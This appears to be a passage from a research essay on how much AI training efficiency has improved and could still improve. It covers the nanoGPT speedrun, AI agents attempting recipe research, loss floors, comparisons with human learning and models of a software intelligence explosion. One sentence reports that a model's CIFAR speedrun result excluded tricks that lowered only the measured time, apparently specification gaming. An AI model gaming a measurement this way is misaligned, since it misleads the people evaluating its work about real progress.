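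The early gains took little work mainly because researchers elsewhere had already developed the methods behind them. METR had a language model estimate the hours behind each record, and by those estimates an original idea took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one. The estimates agree only weakly with what contributors report, but it is believable that original ideas took more work. This difference also gives the thesis some unexpected support, since a contestant with limited resources should try known methods and better settings first.

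Original ideas nevertheless became more common, appearing in only one of the first 20 records (Muon) but in a third of the later ones. Record 58 introduced paired-head attention, for which METR found no clear precedent. Its inventor tried about 30 ideas in three days over a Christmas break, and most of the others failed. Record 62 added a table of learned vectors for pairs of adjacent tokens. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, attributes 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds saved to the table and the rest to a bug fix. But the same entry also shortened the run from 1,765 steps to 1,600 and lengthened the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. The table made the shorter run possible, and the contestant still had to find the right schedule to get the speedup.

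These late ideas mostly had small effects. METR attributes a factor of 21 in the 31-fold improvement up to March 2026 to shallow and moderate changes, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything deeper. Muon accounts for more than half of that remaining factor on a log scale. The n-gram hints came seven months later and had a larger effect than all of them.

### What a contest of this kind selects for

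*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student project at Yale, is unusual in describing the failed attempts as well as the one that worked. The students tried a couple of dozen changes before one succeeded, and their submission cut the record of about 81.8 seconds by 0.6 seconds.

Several ideas failed for reasons specific to the contest. New optimisers such as AdEMAMix keep long averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole run lasts about that long, though AdEMAMix did well in Semenov's longer runs. Starting with shorter sequences sped up each step, but the software had to recompile its code at every change of length, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved. Halving the size of the feed-forward layer saved 13 seconds, but the model missed the target loss by 0.04.

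The successful change starts from an observation about attention. The output y of an attention layer partly repeats the current token's own value vector v, which the network already has from an earlier layer's residual connection. The students subtracted some of the repeated part:

new y = y − tanh(α) × (y · u)u

where u is v scaled to length 1 and α is a number that each attention head learns, starting from zero. A version that always subtracted the whole repeated part narrowly missed the target loss. With learned strengths in six layers, only 36 additional numbers in all, the model could reach the target in 30 fewer steps.

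The students conclude that a replacement starts at a disadvantage in this contest because the old components have had months of tuning, whereas an addition that starts at zero only has to be better than nothing. This is the opposite of the problem with badly tuned baselines. The students had also given each head a learned attention temperature, which controls how sharply it focuses on a few tokens, but training returned every temperature to about 1 within 200 steps, so the existing setting was already right. After this much tuning, a contest is likely to understate how much findings would help a less polished recipe, and it may favour additions over better replacements.

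Some gains also shrink as models get larger. In October 2024, when the small contest's record stood at 12 to 13 minutes and training was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline, Jordan scaled the recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. In January 2025, a scaled-up recipe cut the training time for a 350-million-parameter model from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. That was an 11.9-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold in the small contest at the time. Most of the improvement carried over, but these models are still tiny. The n-gram hints might lose more of their value in large models, which can memorise many common phrases without them.

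### From AutoML-Zero to research agents

Computers searched for training algorithms long before language models could write code. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, started from empty programs with three parts, one to set up a model, one to predict and one to learn. The system repeatedly copied its better programs, changed or inserted simple mathematical instructions at random, and scored the results on small image-classification tasks. It evolved linear models first, then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, and later refinements such as normalised gradients and averaged weights. These were all inventions relative to an empty program, but researchers already knew them, and the tasks were far smaller than any a developer would care about.

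Today's agents instead start with a strong recipe and some knowledge of the literature. In its July 2026 study of expenditure horizons, METR gave six models the code for record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on chips and model use over five days. The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people would have achieved more than the model for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR re-ran their code. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The horizons depend heavily on what human labour costs. If people could find a 1% improvement for $1,000 instead of $2,500, both horizons would fall below $200. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would lower that without making the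 final speed-ups much larger.

Nearly all the useful changes Opus 4.8 found were to settings. It shortened the schedule, gave the last stage a larger share of the steps, and narrowed one attention window. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and found a more varied set of changes. The maintainer judged the best to be a faster data loader, an implementation gain worth 0.4%. GPT-5.5 also averaged the output layer's weights over recent steps, an old technique that this recipe hadn't used there. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and of little use for other models.

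AI systems have also contributed to the official records. METR's list credits four of the first 77 records jointly to an agent and a person, and rates all four as shallow or moderate. One of the agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive later cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

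Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search, on a separate track where contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps, not the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and Opus brought the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. It did this by combining and tuning inventions that people had already published, including a variant of Muon and parts of SOAP. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

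Like human researchers, the agents sometimes made the mistake of testing a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, then dropping it when it did badly. They dropped SOAP this way in the first round, but it was part of the record-setting recipe in the last. A round of trials that removed one component at a time saved about 20 steps, because some of the agent's additions were harmful.

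Newer models have gone further on the same track. By August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covered 153 runs by 18 models, though a few were unfinished. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. Opus 5 closed 53.6%. The published percentages imply that the starting recipe took about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600, so people had moved well ahead of Opus 4.7's May record.

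Fable 5 also set a record in a similar contest with images, where the aim is to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as quickly as possible on a single chip. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a reduction from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, excluding tricks that lowered only the measured time. The gain came from training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. This technique is standard in ImageNet contests, but nobody had published it for this one. It changes only the network's input and schedule, so it counts as a finding on the broad reading. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the idea but never tested it, and one Opus run mistakenly treated it as part of an earlier record. Both models started from an older, slower recipe and gained mainly by shortening the schedule.

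Tests with more varied problems have similar results. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents ten research codebases and four hours on a chip to improve the training algorithm. The agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably. *MLS-Bench* sets 140 tasks in 12 areas and asks for methods that also help in other settings and at other scales. Human experts who examined the agents' proposals rarely found a genuinely new mechanism.

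### Whether the systems or the problems explain this

So far, AI systems have mostly tuned, combined and imported existing methods, partly because of the problems they were given. With a precise score, small adjustments to a heavily optimised recipe bring immediate rewards, and the optimiser track forbids changes to the architecture. People behave in much the same way under these conditions. METR points out that the four records credited to agents look like a random sample of recent human ones, and that four is too few to show that agents have shallower ideas.

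The same contests also show that larger gains were available. METR's agents started from 85.56 seconds and improved the time by 1.5% at most. Seven months later the record on the same task was 6.7 seconds. On the optimiser track, the human record fell by several hundred steps in about three months, under rules that agents also worked with. The failure of the novelty-only search also suggests that it missed available gains, since other searches succeeded on the same problem with the same compute.

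This comparison is hard on the agents, because the whole community took more than two years to find n-gram hints, while an agent's run lasts days. People also discard most of their original ideas. A fairer test would give agents as many attempts as the community has made, which METR estimates took about 1,650 hours of human work up to April 2026, and start them from a less thoroughly tuned recipe. The models' memory makes the second condition hard to meet. When METR started agents from record 12, Opus 4.7 recognised the contest and began applying later records from memory.

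## How much improvement remains

Researchers can only estimate how much more efficient AI training could become, because nobody can test methods that don't exist yet. They extend fitted formulas, compare models with people, or project past progress forward. Their estimates of the remaining improvement range from less than threefold for better use of chips to a million-fold for learning from text.

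### The loss floor

In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training text grow, so the loss, L, approaches its minimum, E. In principle, E is the unpredictability of the text itself. Even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure whether a writer was about to choose "big" or "large".

The original fit put the loss floor, E, at 1.69, and Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.92, so a perfect predictor would raise the geometric mean probability of the correct token only from about 15% to 18%. The floor limits the loss but not the efficiency of training. With the formula's exponents, each halving of the remaining 0.23 takes about 90 times more effective compute. A recipe that became 8,000 times more efficient would halve the gap twice and still be 0.06 above the floor.

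The weakest step is extending a fitted curve to infinite size. The later replication put the floor, E, at 1.82, which differs from the earlier estimate by more than half of the distance that supposedly remained. A fitted floor also includes any weakness that all the tested models share, so a new architecture could have a lower one. OpenAI released the pretraining losses of current models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* but left out the compute used to train them, so nobody outside the company can fit a floor for these models.

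We could infer little about capability even from an exact floor on the loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a hard step of reasoning right, and a new model assigns those tokens a probability of 90%, up from the old model's 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045 (a thousandth of ln 90), yet the new model can do things the old one almost never could. The losses OpenAI published for GPT-4o and o3, 0.904 and 0.902, differ by even less. Forethought makes the same point about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of recent years but which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

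### What tuning present methods could still give

For some existing methods the limits are easier to calculate. One is the saving in text from making a model larger. In a compute-optimal model, the loss due to limited size is β/α times the loss due to limited text. If the developer makes the model infinitely large, the first of these disappears, and the second can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total loss is back where it started. The amount of text can therefore shrink by a factor of

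(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 8.5 with the original constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds this to ten. The saving is a finding, since it changes only the model's size, but it costs unlimited compute and so is no use as an efficiency gain.

Gains from faster programs have a firmer limit, because a chip can't do more than 100% of its peak arithmetic. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the share of that peak that large training runs have achieved: 30% for a single-chip run by Nvidia in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. A developer at 39% can gain at most a factor of 2.6 from better programming on the same chips, unless the program also reduces the precision of its numbers. Byrnes notes that reducing precision has a limit too,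 since a number can't take up less than one bit.

Better training text was the largest finding in Patel and Han's experiment, and its limit is much less clear. Davidson, writing for Forethought, describes a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering removes text far below this ceiling. Developers can add data close to it by rewriting text or by paying experts for demonstrations, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid former investment bankers to build financial models. To go above the ceiling, developers have to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by running a model for a long time on each problem and training on the result.

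Davidson expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve. Developers have already come close to the ceiling in many areas, and he concedes that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Nobody has quantified this effect. But the twelvefold gain from choosing better web pages came from text far below the ceiling, so it can't simply continue.

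### Comparing models with people

People learn language and reasoning from far fewer words than frontier models do, which shows that such learning is physically possible. Patel estimates that a child hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he calls close to a million-fold.

Estimates of the brain's computation are much less certain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second as a plausible range for matching what the brain does, and considered 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, eighteen years (about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds) would take 5.7 × 10²³ FLOPs. The model in the table uses the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs that Mohri and colleagues gave for the largest current runs.

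| | Person aged 18 | Frontier model | Model compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | 50,000 to 1,000,000 times more |
| Total computation (FLOPs) | 5.7 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 900 times more |
| Computation per word or token, at 10¹⁴ tokens | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹² | About 600 times less |

Patel's figure of a million is therefore at the top of his own range. The gap in computation is also far smaller than the gap in text, because the brain appears to do hundreds of times more computation per word than a language model does. Learning as efficiently as a person would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 900, or about three years of progress at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. But the estimate of the brain's computation is the weakest step in this calculation, and Carlsmith's range for it puts the gain anywhere between 9 and 90,000.

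Patel rejects the usual objection that evolution did the brain's pretraining, because the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% coding for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. (At two bits per base pair the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution found something like good hyperparameters and loss functions, and that the brain still learns the equivalent of its weights during life. This seems right, but it also means that evolution supplied something compact, closer to a learning algorithm than to a store of knowledge, and AI researchers would need to find an equivalent.

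Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. Patel puts the total with sight, sound and touch at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between a hundred-fold and a few thousand-fold for a corpus like Qwen3's. Measured in bits, the child can even come out ahead. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of 18 years. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁴ bits at Chinchilla's loss per token.

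But most of those visual bits are redundant, and people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. These points count strongly against the idea that people are intelligent because they take in so much sensory data. They don't show that a child could learn language from text alone, since a blind child still has touch, movement and other people to talk to.

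A model also learns much more than any person, including dozens of languages and facts from thousands of fields. If a person learned only a thousandth as much, Qwen3's 180,000-fold disadvantage would shrink to 180-fold per unit of knowledge. The thousandth is only an illustration, because nobody has a good measure of breadth of knowledge. Patel grants that breadth has great commercial value and that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses.

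His better evidence concerns new skills. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred more teachers, but a pretrained model may need examples from hundreds of experts. A student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning may try each one hundreds or thousands of times. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting 16 years of earlier experience, that is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Part of the driving gap exists because the network has to fit on a computer in the car, and small networks need more data. Trained models can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, though they don't keep what they learned.

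The brain's size explains only part of why people need less text than language models do. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. But if the Chinchilla formula holds, even making a model infinitely large would reduce the text it needs by a factor of only 7 to 8.5. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

### An ideal brain the size of a honeybee's

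AI may be able to learn more efficiently than people do. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses an estimate of how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. In the estimate, which is based on Chinchilla scaling, an ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so this brain is 86,000 times smaller and learns for about 50,000 times longer than a person takes to grow up. Total computation would be about the same as for a person, but much more of it would go into experience and much less into size.

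James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate, and a simple calculation supports his doubt. If synapses count as parameters and words as tokens, the original Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 3.64 for a person. It predicts the same loss for a model with 68 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens, which would take about 170,000 times less computation. Language models of that quality struggle to keep a paragraph coherent, which most 18-year-olds can do without difficulty. The formula was fitted to transformers and evidently doesn't describe how people learn, so we can't use it to estimate how far the brain falls short of an ideal learner.

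### Extrapolating with diminishing returns

A different approach ignores ultimate limits and asks how much harder each further gain is to find. Let R be all the research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software. A common model says that

S is proportional to R^r

where r measures the returns to research. Doubling all past research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. People who study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any more chips, care about whether r is above 1. If AI systems do all the research and work in proportion to S, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

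| r | Growth in total research needed to double efficiency | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

Analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs double every year and efficiency triples, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho reports that published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Several are based on threefold progress a year, and replacing that with Ho's guess of tenfold would roughly double r. If the extreme form of Whitfill's objection about selection bias is right, and the true growth rate is one-ninth of the rate implied by threefold progress, an r of 1.6 falls to less than 0.2.

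Gains that grow with scale also lower r, because training runs would stay about the same size during such an explosion. Using earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Halving r would cancel the doubling that Ho's faster estimate produced. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a strong bottleneck, though he still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

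Karthik Tadepalli, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects that a single r combines. More capable systems can take over more kinds of research task, and more efficient systems can do more work on the tasks they already handle. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is on a "knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all other quantities combined.

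These models can suggest whether progress would speed up, but they don't measure how much improvement remains, because a power law has no upper limit. Estimates of r, the returns to research, also come from a period that included one invention like the transformer. The returns would look quite different in a decade with two such inventions or none.

In his 2025 article for Epoch AI on how fast algorithms can advance capabilities, Josephson expects future progress to depend on how easily researchers find more advances that help only at large scale. Nearly all the examples his team could identify were the transformer and its derivatives, which are too few to estimate a rate of discovery. The team also treated the training text as fixed and left out post-training, so its results don't set an upper limit on the gains from better training text or post-training.

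### Byrnes's case for a different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks the core of language-model training has improved much less than people suppose. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he accepts that the transformer made a huge difference and that compute-optimal sizing corrected one real mistake. Apart from those, he estimates that changes to the architecture, optimiser and tokenizer have probably improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and two for everything Gundlach and colleagues left out, and the upper figures multiply to nine.

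Byrnes checks the estimate against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. The chatbot matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of this roughly 600-fold saving.

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
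| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |

He chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. The check shows that a factor of less than ten is compatible with nanochat's cost, but a different split would be too.

Byrnes connects the small total with an older debate. One view, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. Christiano suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software tools and data, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art within three years. The other view is that thousands of person-years will uncover improvements worth orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, except when the paradigm changes. He expects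 such a change, to a kind of algorithm that would not depend on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to train.

The small total doesn't show that a better kind of algorithm exists, and Byrnes himself calls the analogy weak evidence. A field that has nearly exhausted one approach may have a much better one left to find, or it may be close to the limit of any approach. The comparison with humans is a stronger reason to expect a better algorithm. Humans use text far more efficiently than models do, but their advantage in compute is much less certain, so the comparison only weakly supports the idea that training could take little compute.

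Several replies dispute the estimate. One commenter counts more than 40 innovations where Gundlach's team tested about six, and credits Muon alone with a factor of two, though the tuned comparisons showed a factor between 1.1 and 1.4. Gundlach answered that the paper deliberately covered only the period up to mid-2023 and that he considers many later changes important. Others pointed out that experiments on tiny models could easily miss components that help only large ones. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after such comments.

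Another reply concerns DeepMind's Gopher, which matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in the published recipe obviously explained the result, and the commenter took this as a sign of unrecorded algorithmic skill. Byrnes suspects that the training text explains it, since Gopher's corpus had about 20 times more material from books. A published comparison of finished models can't show which explanation is right.

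Critics also object to what the estimate leaves out. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one, so it could count as an efficiency gain, which Ho and Berg estimated at about tenfold. Byrnes considers it important but counts it separately, as he does techniques for long texts. Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year may include some of these gains. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency by 16,000. Byrnes doesn't believe the core algorithm improved by anything near that much, though Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018.

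### Unexplored settings and missing inventions

Estimates of the improvement remaining in existing methods are small where researchers can calculate them, while estimates for methods nobody has invented yet are large and vague.

| Estimate | Remaining gain | What would supply it | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models infinitely large | 7 to 8.5 times less text | Findings | Extends a fitted formula to infinity |
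| Using chips fully | At most 2.6 times less time | Implementation gains | Uses public figures from 2025 |
| Raising data above human quality | Unknown | Findings, on the broad reading | Nobody has measured the ceiling |
| Matching the brain's computation | About 900 times less compute | Probably inventions | The brain's FLOPs may be wrong by a factor of 100 either way |
| Matching people's use of text | 50,000 to 1,000,000 times less text | Probably inventions | Leaves out senses and breadth |
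| Byrnes's new kind of algorithm | Very large | Inventions | The algorithm doesn't exist |

If people learn from so little text partly because the brain does 600 times more computation per word, developers could get some of the same benefit with existing methods, by repeating text, enlarging models and regularising them more strongly. The experiments with 200 million tokens, about as much as a person hears and reads by adulthood, made training about five times more data-efficient with a combination of settings, ensembles and distillation. Even at the lower end of Patel's range, that leaves a factor of 10,000 or more, and no known setting provides an improvement close to that size.

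Davidson suspects that AI researchers may at first find inventions harder to exploit than people do, a problem he calls a "paradigm tax" in the Forethought article. Today's models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. A new technique starts with a handful of papers, and a model that needs a lot of text to learn will handle it poorly. Developers could generate many examples of the new technique, or they could stay with known methods, which would favour findings. Davidson still expects AI systems to invent an algorithm that learns from as little data as people need. He expects it to work well outside the data centre, just as the learning algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

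### Whether finding the gains needs ever larger runs

If the most valuable changes help only large models, researchers may need growing amounts of compute to find them, or at least to benefit from them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this into a forecast of how long a task AI systems can complete. In its model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. The model assumes that software alone cannot drive an explosion, so it can help explore the consequences of a compute bottleneck but is not evidence that one exists.

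Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, describing innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought notes that reinforcement learning hardly works on a model too weak to succeed occasionally, so GPT-2's developers would have learned little from trying it. Larger runs can also make good ideas easier to notice. By Forethought's rough figures, if nobody had yet invented the transformer, a badly built one tested at today's scale might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which a researcher would still notice.

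If each increase in scale makes new improvements possible, more gains could remain than past progress suggests, and nobody can yet know how many would appear with 10³² FLOPs. But a developer whose compute has stopped growing would be limited to improvements that work at its current scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that these gains inflate estimates of progress but argues that the effect is probably small. The distortion depends on how much compute grows between when an algorithm is discovered and when its benefit is measured. In an example with made-up numbers, mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. Someone who measures it only at the larger scale would credit researchers with a fourfold gain, although nearly all of it came from the growth in compute.

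Davidson thinks companies compare each new model with a recent one instead. In his second example, which also uses illustrative numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

| Measurement (illustrative) | FLOPs used with 2026 algorithms | FLOPs the 2025 algorithms would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each year's actual scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 times |
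| With compute held at the 2025 level | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times |

The first method overstates the gain by a third. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, correcting this would lower r by about 24%, for example from 1.5 to 1.1. In this example, tripling compute multiplies the gain by 1.33. If that relation held and the company waited to measure until compute had grown a thousandfold, the same 2026 algorithms would appear to give a 15-fold gain. If it measured every three months and the improvements arrived evenly, the total overstatement for the year would be only about 7%.

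Frequent measurement helps because it keeps the baseline recent. The historical estimates that start from an LSTM lack this advantage, as do any forecasts that rely on them.

The reply's main weakness is that Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and two months earlier he had written that holding training compute fixed might halve the measured progress. Even if he is right, his guess corrects the measured rate of past progress but doesn't explain how researchers found the algorithms. To discover that a method that does harm at 10²⁰ FLOPs helps at 10²⁵, someone still has to run the larger experiment, or extrapolate well enough to know that it's worth running. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which a company could produce by training one more model with its newest recipe and the previous year's compute budget.
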